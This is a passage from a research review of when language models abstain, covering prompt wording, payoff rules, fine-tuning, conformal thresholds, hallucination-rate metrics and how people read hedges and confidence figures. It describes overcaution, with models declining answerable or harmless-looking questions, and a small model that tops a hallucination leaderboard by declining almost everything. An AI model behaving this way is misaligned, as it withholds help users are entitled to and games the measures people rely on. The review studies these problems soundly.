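The same prompt barely worked on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of it and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of the questions in the earlier experiment. Their results therefore show that some models can follow a threshold with suitable wording, but not that models generally do.

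### Rewards, penalties and wording

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the wording matters so much. It tests a prompt that asks for the model's confidence, announces the payoffs, and lists five norms, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The usual payoffs were 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, so the threshold is 70%.

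The questions came from PopQA, which includes many facts about obscure people and things. After every "I don't know", the researchers asked the model for its best guess, to see whether it had abstained on the right questions. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and gave 81% of those it would have got right.

Their results and those of Kalai and colleagues show how differently this one model behaves under different instructions.

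| Questions | What the prompt contained | Share GPT-5 mini answered |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | The question only | 37% |
| SimpleQA | No credit for abstaining, so guess | Over 98% |
| PopQA | The question only | 97% |
| PopQA | Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% |
| PopQA | Confidence and payoffs | 68% |
| PopQA | The same, with a penalty of 100 | 69% |
| PopQA | Confidence, payoffs and norms | 56% |
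| PopQA | Payoffs and norms, without confidence | 25% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to 99.4%, yet GPT-5 mini answered as often as before, and about 42% of its answers were still wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had much more effect, cutting the share of wrong answers to 28.5%. But with a reward of 40, abstaining always scores higher than answering, and the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. The large reward seems to have made it more cautious without leading it to calculate the best choice.

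The effect of the norms supports this interpretation. The norms don't change the payoffs, so a model that had worked out the 70% threshold would have had no reason to answer less often when Zong and colleagues added them. But GPT-5 mini went from answering 68% of questions to 56%, and it withheld a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, adding the norms helped more than adding the reward for abstaining.

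The benefit of letting the model decide which answers to show also varied by model. Zong and colleagues compared the full prompt with a program that ranked answers by stated confidence and showed the highest-ranked ones, matching the number the model had shown. For GPT-5 mini, 36% of the displayed answers were wrong when the model decided, compared with 32% when the program did. Llama 3 8B did better than the program, with 52% of displayed answers wrong compared with 57%.

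If models respond more to a reward for abstaining than to an equivalent penalty for errors, that would explain part of the difference in results between RiskEval, which used only penalties, and the open-rubric experiment, which used rewards. It probably wouldn't explain all of it, because Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties on a small scale and got results similar to those with rewards.

### Separating the decision from the question

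Another explanation is that models can weigh a gamble but fail to do so while also answering a question. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested this on six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models should always have abstained. On GPQA, they abstained only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers replaced the question with a plain gamble among four options and kept the same payoffs, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time.

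They then split the work into three requests: answer the question, estimate the chance that the answer is right, and decide whether to submit it given the payoffs. The table shows GPT-4o's points per hundred questions when each wrong answer lost 8 points.

| Prompt | MedQA (medicine) | MMLU (57 subjects) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of payoffs | 15 | −12 | −334 |
| Payoffs stated | 16 | −8 | −321 |
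| Three steps in one request | 17 | −17 | −329 |
| Three separate requests | 48 | 33 | −5 |

Telling the models how many points they would gain or lose for an answer hardly helped, and neither did listing the three steps in a single request. Making each step a separate request helped a lot, but GPT-4o still scored below zero on GPQA, where the six models averaged −131. When a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost only 1, separate requests lowered the six-model average on GPQA from 40 to 36, and the models declined questions on which even a random guess would have gained points on average.

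Wu, Tam and colleagues reproduce an output that shows how a model can go wrong in the last step, deciding whether to answer. With 95% confidence and a penalty of 8, an answer is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average, so the model should submit it. In one reply, the model did this calculation and decided to answer. In another, the model skipped the calculation and argued that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain.

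GPT-4o hardly reacted to payoffs in a single request, but it did react when Kumaran and colleagues gave it the threshold as a percentage and told it to compare its confidence with that threshold. Their prompt was also a single request, so splitting the task into separate requests isn't always necessary. However, the model didn't have to convert a penalty into a threshold, which may have been the harder part.

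Model size may also matter. The four models that abstained more under open rubrics were larger than most of those in RiskEval, but no experiment here tested both groups with the same wording and range of penalties. Size also can't explain why GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o each responded to some instructions and not others. For a developer who already knows the threshold, the safest course is to ask the model only for its confidence, recalibrate it, and have a program compare the result with the threshold.

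### When nobody states a threshold

Users rarely state a threshold, so a model could do well on open rubrics and still misjudge ordinary questions. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rubric are closer to real use. Unlike open rubrics, such tests could also measure whether a model can tell for itself which errors would do more harm.

They reply that somebody still has to choose the penalty for each question, and the right penalty is subjective and depends on the context. If the tester doesn't state it, a model may lose points for disagreeing with the tester about the harm of an error rather than for misjudging its own knowledge. Stating the penalty removes that ambiguity and lets a model distinguish an exam, where it should guess, from ordinary use, where it often shouldn't. They compare this to students, who guess more in exams than in everyday life.

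The reply is a convincing defence of the test, but it doesn't solve the user's problem. A company that deploys a model can put a threshold in its standing instructions even if its users never mention one, and open rubrics would show whether the model follows it. Without such an instruction, the model has to judge how harmful an error would be and then act on that judgment. Models that answer too often at a stated threshold of 90% are unlikely to do better when they have to work out the threshold themselves.

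## When does a model abstain too often, and what does that cost?

Unnecessary abstentions are harder to detect than wrong answers because they leave a tester nothing to check. The tester can detect the mistake only by finding out what the model would have said.

### Counting needless abstentions

The tester can ask the declined questions again, telling the model to always guess, and then mark the guesses. An abstention was excessive if the guess's chance of being right was above the reader's threshold (t), the point at which answering becomes better than abstaining. A right guess doesn't prove this, because it may have been lucky, so the tester also needs an estimate of that chance for each guess, such as the model's recalibrated confidence.

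Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and declines the other 400. When the tester makes it guess on those 400, it gets 110 right, or 27.5%. The table below uses invented figures and groups the guesses by their estimated chance of being right. The last three columns show how many points a reader would gain or lose by using each group's answers, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points.

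| Chance of being right | Questions declined | Right when forced | L = 0.25 (t = 20%) | L = 1 (t = 50%) | L = 3 (t = 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 70 | +62.5 | +40 | −20 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | +12.5 | −40 | −180 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | −37.5 | −180 | −560 |

A reader with L = 1 lost 40 points because 100 of the abstentions were excessive. A reader with L = 0.25 lost 75 points because 200 were excessive. A reader with L = 3 lost no points.

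The L = 1 reader can't see the problem from the overall success rate of 27.5%, which is well below that reader's threshold of 50%. Counting right guesses doesn't show it either, because 40 of the 110 right guesses came from groups where guessing left this reader worse off, and the 30 wrong guesses in the first group were risks worth taking.

A model may also decline a sensible number of questions but choose them badly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested for this by making small models answer the questions and ranking their answers by P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. For every 100 questions they had declined, the models gave up about 7 more right answers than if they had declined the same number with the lowest P(True). The test is reliable only if the forced answer is the one the model held back, and models sometimes changed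 their answer when forced to give one. Two ways of allowing for this gave estimates of 1 and 15 instead of 7.

### One line in a prompt

Moon's main experiment shows that a prompt can easily cause models to abstain too often. Moon tested four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), each at three stages of later training, for a total of 12 checkpoints, or saved versions. The prompt contained a short factual question and Kalai and colleagues' open rubric, which gives the threshold and the credit for abstaining. In a second version, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

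At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have raised it. Without the line, the same change in threshold lowered the rate by 5.5 points. Even when the prompt contained no scoring rule, adding the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

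Moon also tried other wordings at the same threshold.

| What the prompt contained | Share of questions declined |
|---|---|
| The rubric, with a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
| The rubric alone | 20% |
| A 3-point penalty for errors, and none for "I don't know" | 24% |
| 0.75 points for "I don't know" and 1 for a right answer | 35% |
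| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| The rubric, with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The prompts in the last four rows supply wording for declining to answer, unlike those in the first three. That wording seems to have influenced the models more than the scoring rule did.

The checkpoints' decisions were also inconsistent. A model with a fixed estimate of its chance of being right can't sensibly decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did it on 40%.

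Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain these results. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, gave it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they answered questions with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

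### How many of the abstentions were needless

To see what the models could have answered, Moon kept only the forced answers whose recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold t. The table compares this external threshold with the models' own decisions under the "I abstain" line. A right answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t.

| Threshold | Answered: model decides | External threshold | Accuracy: model decides | External threshold | Points per 100: model decides | External threshold |
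|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.5 | 0.1 |

Most of the needless abstention occurred at the threshold of 0.5. Per 1,000 questions, the external threshold produced about 390 more answers, of which roughly 270 were right and 120 wrong. Those extra answers benefit a reader who loses as much from an error as they gain from a right answer, but they would hurt a reader with L = 3, who would gain about 270 points and lose about 360. At 0.75, the difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance. The models got only about 47% of the questions right when forced to answer, so declining nine in ten was close to reasonable at the stricter thresholds.

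The models' main mistake at 0.5 was answering too few questions. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, those selected by P(True) were not clearly more accurate than those the model selected itself.

OLMo 3's final version shows why the average success rate is a poor guide to whether a model abstains too often. At a threshold of 0.5, it declined 483 of 500 questions, and when forced to answer those 483, it got only 32% right. Although that rate is below the threshold, using the external threshold to decide when to answer still scored 4.7 points more per hundred questions than the model's own decisions.

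These results come from short factual questions and models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, though not enough. Moon recalibrated each question's P(True) score using marked answers to other questions in the same test. A developer who only had marked answers from another source would probably get worse results.

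### Training that teaches a model to decline

Developers can also teach a model to abstain by fine-tuning it on examples that answer difficult questions with "I don't know". These labels can easily be too strict. If a developer uses that reply whenever the model's one recorded attempt was wrong, it will be the label for 30% of the questions that the model gets right 70% of the time. The reply is also probably the easiest thing in the training data to learn, because it is the same for every question while the right answers differ.

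Moon tested a more careful version on OLMo 3, using 2,276 trivia questions and thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Moon trained the model to give its own answer if its recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold, and to say "I don't know" otherwise. At 0.9, the model was trained to answer only 3.3% of the questions.

After training, the model answered 31% of the test questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, though it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At 0.75 it answered 1%, which is about as useful as always abstaining. It declined 94% to 95% of the questions that it had originally answered correctly with a recalibrated probability above 75%. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share it answered at 0.75 rose from 1% to at least 93%. The model had learned to abstain in response to one form of prompt, largely regardless of what it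 knew.

Training with four thresholds worked better. The model then answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and scored above zero at two thresholds not used in training. It still gained nothing at 0.75, and the request for a short reply again made it answer 93% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B scored above zero at 0.75 after training on just two thresholds. Moon tested only one training recipe and ran the Qwen experiment once, so the failure on OLMo 3 doesn't show that such training can't work.

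Reinforcement learning can even produce a model that always abstains (Che and colleagues, 2026, cited by Moon). Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and the model is right 40% of the time. Answering then loses 1.4 points on average, so training correctly favours abstaining on most questions. But the model may also learn to abstain on questions it would get right 95% of the time.

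Once a model almost always abstains, training may not be able to reverse it. When a method compares eight replies to the same question and all of them abstain, they all score zero, so there is nothing to reinforce. If each reply has a 1% chance of containing an answer, a group of eight will include an answer only 7.7% of the time. Rewarding the model for stating an honest probability avoids this problem because the model gives an answer every time.

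### Safety refusals and blanket hedging

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also decline harmless ones that look similar. A parent who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler uses many of the same words as someone planning a poisoning. If the model replies that it can't be sure and suggests asking a doctor, a grader may attribute the abstention to uncertainty, even though the model could have answered correctly.

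Lowering the confidence threshold wouldn't fix this, because low confidence isn't why the model declines. A tester could detect the problem by comparing how often the model declines alarming and neutral questions that it answers equally accurately when forced to answer. If it declines the alarming ones more often, something other than uncertainty is responsible.

Blanket hedging is harder to count. A model that ends every reply with "this may be inaccurate, so please consult a professional" has still answered, but the warning is the same on its best and worst answers, so it doesn't help readers tell which are more likely to be right. Other replies hedge so much that they never commit to an answer. In Moon's tests without the "I abstain" line, 12.7% of replies openly declined to answer. The grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions even though their first sentence didn't say so, and a program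 that searches for "I don't know" would miss these.

### Answering the unanswerable

Models also make the opposite mistake of answering when they should abstain. *AbstentionBench*, which Kirichenko and colleagues assembled from 20 data sets, measures whether models abstain when a question can't be answered as asked. They tested 20 models that were at the frontier in 2025 and found that larger models were hardly better at this. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on questions in mathematics and science, the subjects developers had trained the reasoning models on.

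*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could internally recognize whether a problem was solvable but often didn't state this in their answers. This suggests that models don't always lack the relevant information. Like the models that ignored a stated probability, these models had trouble turning an estimate into a decision.

A developer who tests a model only on unanswerable questions could make it worse without noticing. A program that always abstains would get a perfect score on that test, and Moon's "I abstain" line might look like a great improvement. A fair test also needs answerable questions, so that needless abstentions lower the model's score.

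### What a low hallucination rate hides

The company Artificial Analysis publishes a widely used test of factual knowledge in fields including health, law and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. A model with 50% accuracy and a 20% hallucination rate gets 10% of all questions wrong, and declines or only partly answers the other 40%. This is also why accuracy and hallucination rate can add up to more than 100%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for GPT-5, which means it got about 49% of all questions wrong.

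The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to L = 1. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 but had the highest accuracy. The other figures in the table follow from the published ones, with some rounding.

| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
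|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude gets about nine more questions right per hundred than Gemini, but its hallucination rate is about six times as high. Claude is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good; otherwise, Gemini is.

These figures don't show whether Gemini abstained too often, because they don't measure how it would have done if forced to answer every question. It declined or partly answered about 370 of every 1,000 questions. For a reader with L = 1, answering all of those would add 74 points if Gemini got 60% of them right, but subtract 296 points if it got 10% right.

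A low hallucination rate can be misleading. On the version of the test used before October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed the lowest rate of any model, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Chinese group OpenBMB. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B* (2026), its net score was −1, while similar-sized models scored between −70 and −89. The 1% rate and the −1 score imply that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly. A program that always abstained would have had a hallucination rate of 0% and a slightly higher net score.

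On OpenBMB's page for the model, a user asked whether its win over the leading commercial models was a mistake. A reply, apparently from the developers, said that the measure can reward a small model for often declining to answer, and that readers should also look at its accuracy and how many questions it answers.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the group's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of the total right. It scored −12, compared with −53 for Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5 9B, which got twice as many right. Abstaining was clearly better at L = 1, but MiniCPM5-2B still answered too many questions for a reader with that threshold, since only 28% of its attempts were right.

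### What a withheld answer costs

Moon and Artificial Analysis measure points lost on tests. They don't measure whether a patient was treated later or a lawyer missed a useful precedent, so the practical harm from abstaining too often is uncertain. That harm depends largely on what the person would do without the answer.

Suppose a lawyer half-remembers a case and asks a model for its name. Finding the case unaided would take 40 minutes, while checking a suggested name in a legal database takes two. A suggestion is worth checking if it has more than a 5% chance of being right, because 5% of 40 minutes is two minutes. A model that declines to answer when it is less than 75% confident would withhold many useful leads. But 75% is far too low if the lawyer would put the name straight into a court filing. Courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented.

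Needless abstention can also be expensive when errors are serious. Imagine a researcher using a model to sort 1,000 papers for a medical review into relevant and irrelevant. Reading a paper that the model declines to sort takes three minutes, and a wrong decision costs an hour to put right. L is therefore 20, and the model should decide only if it is more than about 95% sure. If it declines 200 papers on which it is 99% sure, the researcher loses about eight hours:

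200 × (0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 60) = 474 minutes

In medicine, abstaining is likely to harm some users more than others. A hospital doctor with a drug reference open loses perhaps a minute when a model declines to answer, while a patient with a rare disease may have nowhere else to look and may reasonably want even an uncertain answer. Models also tend to know less about rare subjects, so a model with a fixed confidence threshold would abstain most often where other sources are hardest to find.

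### Setting the threshold outside the model

An external threshold, t, can prevent both kinds of mistake at once. A program compares the model's recalibrated confidence with t, so raising t can never lead to more answers, and nobody has to reword the prompt to make the model comply. This method requires an extra query for each answer and enough marked answers to recalibrate the confidence.

Moon's results for OLMo 3 suggest how many marked answers that takes. At a threshold of 0.75, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 3. Per hundred questions, the external threshold scored −4.2 points with 100 marked answers, +2.3 with 200 and +3.6 with 2,540. P(True) without recalibration scored −88.7.

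As with any recalibration, the marked answers must also come from similar questions. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the external threshold of 0.75 let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than always abstaining. Recalibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the program too cautious, but it still beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5.

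Training may still be better in some cases. Moon, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty, and these models beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. A developer would need to know the penalty in advance and keep several models, so this approach suits a company with one fixed use better than a general chatbot.

### A guarantee on the answers that remain

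Conformal abstention and related methods set the threshold to keep the error rate among the answers shown below a limit.

1. The developer sets a limit, such as 10% errors, and accepts a 5% risk that the procedure will fail to meet it.
2. The developer collects marked answers and lists some confidence thresholds in advance, from strict to lenient.
3. At the first threshold, 80%, the model gives 200 answers and 12 are wrong. The observed error rate is 6%, but the true rate could be higher. A standard calculation puts its 95% upper bound at 9.6%, so this threshold passes.
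4. At 70%, the model gives 260 answers and 21 are wrong. The observed rate is 8.1%, but the upper bound is 11.4%, so this threshold fails. The developer stops and uses 80%.

If new questions resemble the marked ones, there is at least a 95% chance that the chosen threshold keeps the error rate at or below 10%. This guarantee holds no matter how poor the confidence scores are, but poor scores will leave few answers to show.

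The safety margin can cause needless abstention. The 70% threshold failed although its observed error rate was within the limit, and it might have passed with more marked answers. With fewer than 29 answers at the first threshold, the system would have to decline every question, even if all of those answers were correct. This would still satisfy the guarantee, which covers only the answers shown, not the correct ones withheld.

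The limit also applies to the average error rate. If half the answers shown have a 98% chance of being right and half have an 82% chance, the overall error rate is 10%. A reader with L = 9 should still reject the second half, which would lose an average of 0.8 points per answer. A reader with L = 1 would want answers with a 60% chance of being right, but a 10% limit may exclude many of them. The guarantee no longer holds if the questions change or, as Doula and Mühlhäuser found for conformal sets, if an operator runs the model at a different numerical precision.

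### A low-confidence answer in place of a refusal

A model can also show the answer it would have withheld, with the chance that it is right. In the example of 1,000 questions, it would label the first 100 declined guesses "about 70%" and the next 100 "about 30%". A reader who needs at least a 50% chance of a right answer would use only the first group, and one who needs at least 20% would use both. For the last 200, where the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, "I don't know" is usually enough unless the guess is easy to check.

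Replacing "I don't know" with a guess and a probability works only if the probability is accurate, and models often give inaccurate ones when asked. The final versions of Moon's four small models stated at least 90% confidence in 64% to 99% of their forced answers, although no checkpoint got more than 61% of those answers right. Asking such a model to guess would often turn a harmless refusal into a confident error. The probability should come from confidence that has been recalibrated with enough graded low-confidence answers to distinguish a 30% guess from a 5% one.

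Tests that don't score the stated odds may discourage replacing abstentions with guesses, even when the odds are accurate. If the model in the example gave all 400 guesses it had declined to make, with accurate odds, its net score at L = 1 would fall by 18 points per hundred questions. A reader who used the odds would lose no points and could gain 4 per hundred questions.

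## Do people decide better with numbers than with hedges or refusals?

Accurate odds help only people who read them correctly and act on them. In experiments, people usually respond when a model states its uncertainty. There is much less evidence that they then make better decisions, partly because many experiments measured trust or satisfaction and gave participants no decision to make.

### What readers can tell from an answer

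*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025) compared language models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in them. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They couldn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers took from the probabilities of the answer letters or from P(True). The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now old.

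Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence, so the explanations didn't convey useful information about reliability that was available in the models. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in replies of about 9 to 100 words. Readers were more confident when the models said they were surer. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement like "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

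The researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the cases where the wording happened to match that confidence, such as a "not sure" reply when confidence was low. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. But no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so we don't know whether people would learn to rely on such wording or stop noticing it.

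Honest wording did not improve decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer, and they picked the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Steyvers and colleagues explain that participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model's answers.

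The task also partly explains this result. Someone who has to pick one of four options should pick the likeliest, whether its probability is 40% or 90%, so the number helps only if they have other information. The dishwasher owner, by contrast, can decide not to buy the pump. The experiment therefore probably understates how much honestly stated confidence helps people who can choose whether to act.

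### Doubt in the right place

In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges in a model's search answers made people's own answers more accurate, but also made people less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it, according to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026). Villavicencio, Pan and Wang note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did.

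A hedge helps most when it appears only on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this ideal case by adding hedges to only the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct turns was 74% with the hedges and 79% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Suppose an AI partner makes 100 suggestions, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. A person gains 1 point for each right suggestion they accept. If they lose 1 point for each wrong suggestion they accept, the hedges raise their score from 24 to 31 points at the acceptance rates above. If they lose 3 points instead, the hedges raise it from −23 to 4.

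The benefit was much less clear when the hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty. Of these 42 hedges, 29 were on wrong turns and 13 on correct ones. People accepted fewer of the flagged wrong turns but also fewer correct turns, and neither change was statistically significant. A percentage based on the same uncertainty would have the same weakness.

### What "likely" means to different people

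Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues understood that "somewhat sure" is stronger than "not sure", but the probability a reader attaches to either phrase is much harder to determine. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 people in the UK lottery tickets that could win 200 pence. They told 51 people the chance of winning as a number and the other 149 as a phrase, then asked each person for the lowest price they would sell at. The phrases came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

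| Phrase | Number given instead | Lowest and highest readings | Ticket's average value | Price with number | Price with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% | 0–95% | 2p | 75p | 76p |
| Unlikely | 25% | 0–80% | 50p | 98p | 89p |
| About as likely as not | 50% | 2–100% | 100p | 120p | 109p |
| Likely | 75% | 25–100% | 150p | 154p | 140p |
| Virtually certain | 99% | 20–100% | 198p | 173p | 163p |

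The extreme readings may come from careless participants, but ordinary readings also varied widely. The median reading of "likely" was 70%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

People asked for less when they had only a phrase instead of a number. For "likely", the gap was 14 pence, which could be due to chance. Among people who had read the phrase roughly as intended, it was 23 pence and statistically significant, after allowing for age, gender and other differences. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds that Ellsberg's urn illustrates. Even a reader who guesses the intended probability can't be sure the guess is right.

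Numbers did not always lead to better prices. When the chance of winning was 50%, the group given the phrase set a price closer to the ticket's average value. Both groups wanted about 75 pence for a ticket worth 2 pence on average, so a precise probability doesn't prevent people from overvaluing a small chance of winning.

The setting also affects which phrase people choose for the same probability. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes an experiment in which people heard that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. Those who thought the destination was Calcutta tended to call this "somewhat unlikely", while those who thought it was Honolulu tended to call it "quite unlikely". The Calcutta group later remembered a higher number. A model trained on human writing may also vary its phrases with the setting.

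Small changes in wording can also affect how much people rely on an answer, by more than most writers would intend. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% of the time when it began "I'm pretty certain it's".

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues studied how people in 24 countries interpret the IPCC's phrases for probability. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but Fordham University reports that the vast majority of participants read it as around 70% in a sentence about heat waves and heavy rain. Adding the numeric range beside the phrase takes only a few characters. It helped most with the most extreme terms, doubling the share of readings that matched the IPCC's definitions, though many readers may still have misread them.

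Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors use a narrower range when the evidence allows it, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* (Shaping Tomorrow's World) objects that a range doesn't show whether experts share the same imprecise view or sharply disagree. The objection is fair, but the word "likely" alone doesn't show that either.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) raises the idea that a model could also adapt its phrases to each user. The model would first have to learn what each person means by "likely", which it wouldn't need to do if it said "about 70%".

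### False precision

Critics worry that percentages make a rough estimate look like a measurement. Rounding removes the surplus digits, but many readers still don't know what the percentage refers to. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about displays such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the model had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

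Stating the claim that a probability refers to leaves less room for these misreadings. For example, "There is about an 85% chance that this dose is correct" is clearer than "Confidence: 85%". Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a score represents, though they didn't test whether an explanation improves decisions. Replacing the number with a verbal hedge would not solve the problem, because readers would then have to guess the probability as well as what it refers to.

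### Numbers that people ignore

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 AI users in the United States. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. The answer was right or wrong, and it appeared with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), sources, sources with matching language, or nothing extra.

Averaged over all the formats that showed confidence, people rated answers only slightly more accurate when the stated confidence was high (3.77 out of 5) than when it was low (3.62). People who saw percentages trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who saw labels such as "high confidence" (by 0.13 standard deviations), but not significantly less than those who saw no indicator. Lower trust isn't necessarily a fault here, since some answers were wrong and the displayed confidence was unrelated to whether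 an answer was correct.

Participants had nothing to gain by using the number, and people seem to give numbers more attention when using them brings a benefit. In the lottery experiment, the average price rose from 75 pence when the stated probability was 1% to 173 pence when it was 99%. The ticket's average value rose about twice as much, so people used the numbers but didn't adjust enough.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites older research in which clinicians made more accurate diagnoses with medical AI that gave confidence scores than with the same kind of help without them. Clinicians may have benefited, unlike Steyvers and colleagues' participants, because they can often add knowledge of their own.

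Some people will act on a doubtful answer despite a hedge. Even when hedges were perfectly placed, people accepted 34% of the hedged wrong turns. This is a reason to withhold a weak guess when a mistake would be serious, but not to withhold every weak guess, because the hedges also prevented many mistakes.

### The appeal of a confident answer

People often prefer a false answer to no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of correct and false answers. For some participants, two or four of the replies were refusals such as "I'm unable to answer that question."

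Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals. A false answer scored roughly 1.6 points higher than a refusal on a five-point scale, calculated from the reported averages. On average, participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they had not simply mistaken them for correct answers. A developer who trains a model on such ratings may therefore reward guessing, one of the suspected causes of overconfidence.

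The ratings measure what people like, which can differ from what helps them. Participants did not have to act on the answers, so false ones did them no harm. Refusals also did not lower participants' overall rating of the system, so occasional abstention may harm a product less than the ratings of single replies suggest. But participants who had seen refusals did not consider the system's other answers any more accurate.

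Giving a short reason made rare refusals more acceptable. With two refusals in 18 replies, adding an explanation such as "I found conflicting information" raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues did not test replies that gave a best guess with odds. People might prefer these to refusals, because they would have an answer to consider.

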